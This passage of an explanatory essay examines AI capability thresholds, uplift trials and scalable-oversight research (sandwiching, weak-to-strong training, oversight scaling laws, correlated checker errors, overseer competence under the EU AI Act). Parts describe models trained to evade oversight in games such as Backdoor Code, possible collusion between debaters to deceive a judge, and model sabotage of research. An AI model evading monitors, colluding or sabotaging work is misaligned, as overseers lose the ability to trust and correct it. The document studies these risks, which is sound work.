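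Anthropic (2026) had already acknowledged in February that showing a model had not crossed the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It responded sensibly by publishing a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

Even with better surveys, the threshold would shift because the job itself changes. Suppose a junior researcher in 2024 spent 70% of the week writing code and 30% planning experiments and interpreting results. Once a model writes the code, the company will probably hire junior researchers for planning and interpretation. A model that could have done the whole 2024 job would then fail at the 2026 job, and might never reach the threshold however much it improved.

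### From a role to a rate of progress

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new research threshold is whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This scale is still based on human performance, because people did nearly all the research in those years.

Some readers thought this might mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, and described the change as minor. The two readings can differ widely because research also needs computing power. If progress rises with the square root of research work when computing power is fixed, doubling every researcher's productivity would speed up progress by only 41%, and doubling the rate of progress would take four times the productivity. Under Anthropic's reading, a company could hand over much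 more of its research to AI before the threshold applied.

A doubling also needs a unit. Anthropic's 2025 policy used effective training compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. It estimated the yearly growth from three factors:

4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

Two average years of progress in one year would therefore multiply effective compute by 35², which the policy rounds to 1,000. But the factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If it were 2, effective compute would grow about 24-fold in an average year and about 550-fold in two. A year of 700-fold growth would then count as 2.1 times normal progress, compared with 1.8 times if the factor were 3, so the informal estimate alone could determine whether the company had crossed the threshold.

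Anthropic now uses the term "aggregate AI capabilities". These are harder to measure than effective compute because, as Gregory Lewis pointed out, nobody has an interval scale for capability.

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Anthropic therefore still compares the model with human workers alongside the new acceleration measure, but the comparison now covers more than entry-level staff.

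### What a rate of progress leaves out

To attribute a speed-up to AI, a company has to estimate how fast it would have progressed without AI. This is hard because it has no second company to compare itself with, and it will usually have hired more people and bought more chips in the same year, which can also speed up progress.

The measure can also come too late. A company that waits to observe a year of doubled progress will have been using the model that caused it for much of that year. The 2025 policy also allowed projections, but these depend on the kind of judgement that made the survey unreliable.

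The acceleration threshold's larger omission is sabotage. A model with a junior researcher's access to code and experiments can damage them even if progress hasn't sped up. A chip shortage, for example, could hold back progress while the model takes over one job after another. Anthropic's sabotage reports partly fill this gap.

In biology, Anthropic appears to have moved in the opposite direction, from defining a threshold by a model's effect to defining it by a human role. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of policy changes, describes the new wording of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier version concerned help given to expert teams with moderate resources. Since May 2026, the threshold has concerned whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic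 calls this a clarification. The new wording may well be closer to what the company fears, but testing whether a model can replace the world's best specialists is likely to run into the same problems as testing whether it can replace a junior researcher, with far fewer people qualified to judge.

### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

A controlled experiment can directly measure how much a model helps people, by comparing those who have it with those who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Leading models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, so one might have expected them to make beginners much more capable.

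The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

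The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

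The researchers afterwards added an analysis that combined all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it can't rule out that they doubled a beginner's chances of success on a typical task.

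Part of the gap between test scores and results probably arises because experts write the questions in biology tests, using the right technical terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong answer. The models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials for one of the core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Morris and colleagues had described a similar gap for the image generator DALL-E 2, which they rated as Expert but thought might be only Competent for most users, because good prompts were hard to write.

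The participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether AI helped. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial doesn't match Anthropic's 2025 threshold exactly. That threshold gives the attacker funding and up to a year, whereas the participants had 156 hours, about a month of full-time work. A real attack would also be harder because it would require obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do. The tested models are now more than a year old, so the result is a baseline for later trials and shouldn't reassure anyone about the models of late 2026.

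### Research agents judged by the original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, also tested research ability by its results. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agent couldn't have looked up or memorised the answers, because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who had written the papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

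One paper scored 2 and the other scored 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

| Part of the work | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Engineering | Ran hundreds of experiments, repaired failing machines and overcame every technical obstacle but one |
| Choosing a direction | Proposed ideas close to the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five |
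| Using criticism | Received rejections from their own AI reviewer in every round, and responded mostly by adding caveats |
| Managing resources | Left more than half of the budget for model use unspent |
| Following instructions | Exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have led the conference to reject both papers unread |

Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators who study AI for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance, so most expected the rejections. But they misjudged which part of the job would be hard for the agents. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

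The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. The rejections themselves are still probably sound, because a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, and the AI reviewers had raised many of the same criticisms.

The study's implications for a threshold based on a job are less clear. Nobody gave the same questions and the same six days to a junior researcher, who might also have produced a paper that the conference would reject. The original authors had worked on their questions for months. So the study shows that the agents fell short of the standard for publication, but not how they compare with an entry-level employee. The same results could support calling the agents interns, since they did the technical work well but needed somebody else to decide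 what was worth doing.

This division of work is also the one that worries METR. Its review argues that AI could greatly accelerate progress by taking over the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the direction. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s* / *k*)

If execution takes 80% of a project's time and agents do it ten times as fast, the whole project runs 3.6 times as fast, even though no researcher's job has been fully automated. If execution takes 50% of the time, the speed-up is 1.8 times. These are upper estimates for real projects, because agents can't shorten an experiment that needs a week on the available chips. Even so, a model can fail the test for automating a researcher's job and still come close to the threshold for acceleration.

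Developers' own claims about such savings are hard to check. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The claim does not appear in the model's 81-page system card.

### Copies, speed and numbers

A job title describes what one person can do, usually in about 40 hours a week. A company whose model reaches the level of a junior researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. Anthropic has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform.

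An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as an employee on a 40-hour week. If it is also five times as fast, it can attempt as much as 21 employees, and 1,000 such agents can attempt as much as 21,000. In practice they would achieve far less, because agents wait for experiments, compete for the same chips and repeat one another's work. The number of agents on Anthropic's platform also doesn't show how much useful research they did. Still, a role-based threshold has the same wording for one additional junior researcher as for several thousand, which a hiring manager would treat as different decisions.

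Running many copies of an agent helps most when someone can easily tell good work from bad. Suppose each attempt at a research question has a 5% chance of producing a good paper. 100 independent attempts would produce five good papers on average, with a 99.4% chance of at least one. If a reviewer accepts all the good papers and a tenth of the bad ones, about two-thirds of the 14 or 15 accepted papers will be bad. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might sort the papers, since they reliably rejected the agents' drafts. But both of the final papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

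The attempts may not be independent, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. If the model tends to abandon its best idea after a weak test, as it did in both projects, 100 copies may each abandon a good idea. If they all reach the same conclusion, an overseer could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

The number of agents also affects how many reviewers a company needs. If 30,000 agents each produce one result a day and each result takes ten minutes to review, the company needs 625 full-time reviewers. An intern's manager can read everything the intern writes, so calling the agents interns implies supervision that the company may not be able to provide.

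An effect-based threshold handles this better, because a doubling of progress counts the same whether it comes from one brilliant system or a million mediocre ones. For weapons, the relevant number is how many people make an attempt. If a model makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also persuades twice as many people that they could try, it leads to 2.8 times as many successes. A trial like Hong and colleagues' can measure only the change in each attempt's chance of success.

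A developer that keeps job titles in its policy could add a quantity to them, such as the number of agents working at once or the share of the agents' results that no person has reviewed. It can measure both directly, without asking employees to guess what the model might be able to do in three months.

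## Overseers weaker than the system they oversee

Reviewing more of a model's work helps only if the reviewers can recognise bad work. Bainbridge doubted that operators could check a computer that makes better decisions than they do, and AI developers now face the same problem. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervision that still works after a system becomes better at the task than its overseers.

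It is hard to test how well an overseer judges a stronger system, because checking the overseer's judgments requires knowing whether the system's answers are right. Researchers therefore set up experiments in which the overseer is weaker than the system, but they have the right answers to check its judgments against.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, in which a model is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without outside expertise. Once they are satisfied, experts grade the results. For example, people with no medical training might try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, which doctors would then judge. The aim is to find a method reliable enough to use without the experts, because nobody could grade the answers of a model that surpassed everyone.

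In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version, using answer keys instead of experts. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU. Another five answered 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They could chat with an Anthropic model far weaker than today's. Afterwards they answered 100 different questions without it.

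| | Exam questions | Stories with a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding people to a more accurate AI usually made the results worse. One likely reason is that these participants could question the model. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

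The participants were worse at knowing when they were wrong. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. Their combined vote got 22 of the 100 questions wrong, including about 16 of the 84 it answered with maximum confidence. An expert who checked only the answers with less than maximum confidence would have missed nearly three-quarters of the errors.

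Two features of the experiment may have made the results look better than they should. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have that feedback. The researchers also excluded one person from each group who had scored far above the rest without the model (84% and 89%). This was reasonable, because those two were not weaker than the model, but it left only eight people and made it harder to notice cases where the model didn't help.

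### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Overseers also influence a model during training by providing the answers or ratings it learns from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) examines what happens when many of those answers are wrong, with a small model in place of the human supervisor.

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it answer new questions. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
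2. Train a large model, the student, on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. The student's accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same large model on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula as

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

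If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from training on text, so the supervisor's answers mainly need to show it which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did.

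PGR doesn't measure how often the student fails. A supervisor at 90%, a student at 96% and a ceiling of 100% also give 0.6, but that student gets 4% of the answers wrong instead of 28%. Calculating PGR also requires correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman system wouldn't have.

A supervisor that is useful in training may be useless as a checker. Suppose the supervisor with 60% accuracy and its student with 72% accuracy answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The student is right on 56 of the 60 that the supervisor gets right, and on 16 of the other 40. They disagree on 20 questions, and the student is right on 16 of those. If the supervisor overruled the student whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 60%. The supervisor would also approve 24 of the student's 28 errors, because it gives the same wrong answers.

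The results varied greatly by task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the supervisor was closer to the student in size. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

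Burns and colleagues improved some of these figures by changing the training to strengthen the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where it disagreed with its supervisor. For the weakest supervisor and largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. But no method worked on every task.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on this kind of training. The supervisor has to do well on new questions, and its confidence has to match its accuracy. Too much training on the supervisor's answers makes the student copy the supervisor's mistakes. The sandwiching experiment suggests that human supervisors may not meet the confidence condition.

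### Why a small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person

Burns and colleagues identify two main reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The first is that language models learn from human writing, so they become good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. They get no comparable training in imitating small models. A student model might therefore copy more of its supervisor's errors when the supervisor is human.

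The second is that people have written about many of these tasks, so the large model had probably seen good answers to similar questions before the experiment. A superhuman model's best knowledge might not appear in any human text, and might be harder to bring out. An experiment with image models is somewhat reassuring about this. The student first learned from images without any labels, and a weak supervisor then trained it to classify them. The student still did much better than the supervisor.

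The small and large models also shared a general design and the same training text, so their differences were probably more a matter of degree than those between a person and a model. Burns and colleagues suggest checking the results by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise a strong model. This would test whether human mistakes are easier to copy than a small model's, though children's mistakes may still differ from those of an expert working at the limit of their knowledge.

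### Oversight success and the rating gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT, 2025) examines how the chance of successful oversight depends on how much weaker the overseer is than the system it oversees. It measures general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On the Elo scale, which is also used to rate Go players, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

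The researchers had language models play four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. They rated each model separately in each role, because a model may be better at evading checks than at making them. They related these ratings to general ability, assuming that skill in a role stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once extra ability no longer helps.

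How fast skill at overseeing and skill at evading rise with general ability matters as much as the gap in general ability between the overseer and the system. If 100 points of general ability add 100 points of skill at overseeing and none at evading, oversight gets easier as both sides improve, but it gets harder if those gains are reversed.

In debate, one of the four games, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, each seeing what the other has said. A weaker model, which can't see the text the question is based on, reads the transcript and picks a winner. The hope is that a judge who can't find the flaw in an argument will recognise it when an equally capable opponent points it out.

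On three of the four sets of questions, the judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. On the fourth, neither rating changed much. This is encouraging because it suggests that a developer could improve oversight by improving the judge. But it depends on the debaters opposing each other, and two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. False answers may also be easier to defend than true ones on some questions.

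The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the overseer is 400 points behind.

| Game | Estimated success | Success from random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 50% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Almost none |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Almost none |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Almost none |

The table gives little reason to prefer debate at this gap. Debate appears to be by far the safest, but a judge who tossed a coin would do almost as well.

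All four figures are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. No people acted as overseers, and the models attacked the oversight only because the researchers told them to.

### Overseeing in several steps

The estimates assume that developers can divide a large gap into smaller ones. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, then

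chance of success = [1 + 10^((D/*n* − A)/400)]^(−*n*)

Here D is the total gap in general ability, *n* is the number of steps, and A is the overseer's advantage over an equally able opponent. The table shows the results for a gap of 400 points.

| Overseer's advantage | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% |

In these examples, dividing the capability gap into smaller steps helps only when the task already favours the overseer. Burns and colleagues trained models in stages and also found that the benefit depended on the task. Intermediate models helped considerably with chess puzzles, slightly with language questions, and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

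The formula also treats the steps as independent. In practice, a bad model that passes the first check becomes the overseer for the second, so one failure can make the next more likely.

A developer can change the task more easily than the rating gap. If the model has to show evidence that the overseer can look up, as the people with the stories did, the overseer gains an advantage without becoming more capable.

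### Checkers that make the same errors

A second checker can also compensate for a weak one, but the benefit depends on how much their misses overlap, as it does with the operator and the machine in the control room. Two checkers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, and up to 10% if they aren't.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined how much the errors of language models overlap. The calculation has to allow for agreement by chance. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82%. An earlier measure called error consistency therefore counts only the agreement beyond this:

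*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two checkers who each miss 10% of errors, *k* translates directly into joint misses.

| Error consistency, *k* | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% |
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after allowing for chance. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

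The study can't establish why this happens, and it doesn't include today's best models or longer tasks. But it casts doubt on the common plan of having one company's model check another's, because models from different companies may still miss the same errors.

Similarity also affects how models grade each other. When nine models graded other models' written answers without an answer key, they gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's large Qwen models judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. Their true scores on multiple-choice versions of the questions were 41% and 51%, so the judge overestimated both by a wide margin and ranked them in the wrong order.

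### How a difference in kind can help

Differences between models' errors also help in training. Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, and the student usually gained more when it and its supervisor made different mistakes. On questions that the supervisor got right but the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers, students trained by the weak supervisor were right 42% of the time. So the supervisor could teach its student new things as well as bring out what it already knew, and the "ceiling" in the PGR formula isn't an upper limit.

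This gives people a role in oversight even when they are less accurate than a machine. Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of errors. Adding a second AI checker that also misses 10%, with an error consistency of 0.5 between the two, would reduce the share of errors that both miss to 5.5%. A person who misses 40% of errors, but independently of the AI, would be a better second checker despite ranking last on accuracy, because the share that both miss would fall to 4%.

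A difference in kind between human and machine abilities makes a machine's failures harder to predict, but it also makes people and machines less likely to miss the same errors when both check the same work. To benefit from this, an organisation has to have people check some of the work that looks easy or that the AI checker has approved.

The benefit isn't guaranteed, because people often accept plausible wrong answers, and an AI checker may accept the same ones. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier research in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. An organisation can measure the overlap by giving both checkers the same planted errors and counting the ones that both miss. It should also count false alarms, because two checkers who can each stop work will stop more good work than one would.

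### The overseer's competence in law

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires organisations using a system the Act classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier to design the system so that overseers can understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, though, since a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion.

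As of October 2026, neither duty applied yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text, the requirement for competent overseers stayed the same.

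"Necessary competence" can sensibly be read as a criterion-referenced standard, which people meet if they can oversee a particular system. An overseer could meet it while being worse than the system at the task itself. But the sentence in Article 26 sets no test or pass mark, so an employer needs some other way to show that its overseers are competent.

### Measuring the skills of a human overseer

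For people who supervise AI agents, a suitable test may not exist yet. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed 24 studies, most of them about ways to measure how competently people use AI. He found no validated test for individuals that covered the full set of skills he considers necessary, although some covered parts of it. An overseer should be able to:

- give an agent only the permissions that the task requires
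- notice when new evidence means that the agreed plan no longer works
- decide whether to continue, narrow the task, return to an earlier version, restart or ask for help
- keep the review separate from the work under review
- prevent agents that work in parallel from interfering with one another
- look for evidence that the work is finished instead of accepting the agent's report
- record which checks failed or didn't take place.

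Verí worked alone and did a targeted search rather than an exhaustive one, so he may have missed a relevant test. The list is also his own proposal, and nobody has shown that these skills together make someone a good overseer.

Self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of competence. Verí combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI knowledge with their test scores and found a correlation of 0.055, which means self-ratings explained about 0.3% of the variation in scores. The estimate is uncertain because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest contains an unexplained inconsistency in its statistics, but the result gives employers no reason to accept a self-rating as evidence of competence.

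More specific questions may work better. Verí describes six studies from 2026 by Lau and colleagues, with 1,341 participants, that developed a questionnaire about how people check and think about AI output. People with higher scores used more ways of checking and judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. The questionnaire covers one skill an overseer needs, but not how to limit an agent's permissions or recover from its mistakes.

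Realistic exercises seem more promising for those skills. In a US Navy robotics training programme, a task that simulated the job revealed more about people's practical AI skills than general tests did. Verí suggests changing a fact partway through such an exercise and watching what the overseer does. He also recommends setting a separate minimum for each essential skill, because knowing a lot about AI doesn't make up for giving an agent permission to change files it only needs to read.

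An employer should not rely too heavily on a short test. If an overseer catches 27 of 30 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 73% to 98%. Estimates for each type of error would be even less certain.

Sandwiching can test overseers on real work while better experts are still available. Ordinary reviewers could check an agent's results, and a leading specialist could then re-examine a random sample, including results the reviewers had approved with confidence. Where no specialist is better than the agent, the employer could use cases whose outcome will become clear later, such as forecasts or repairs.
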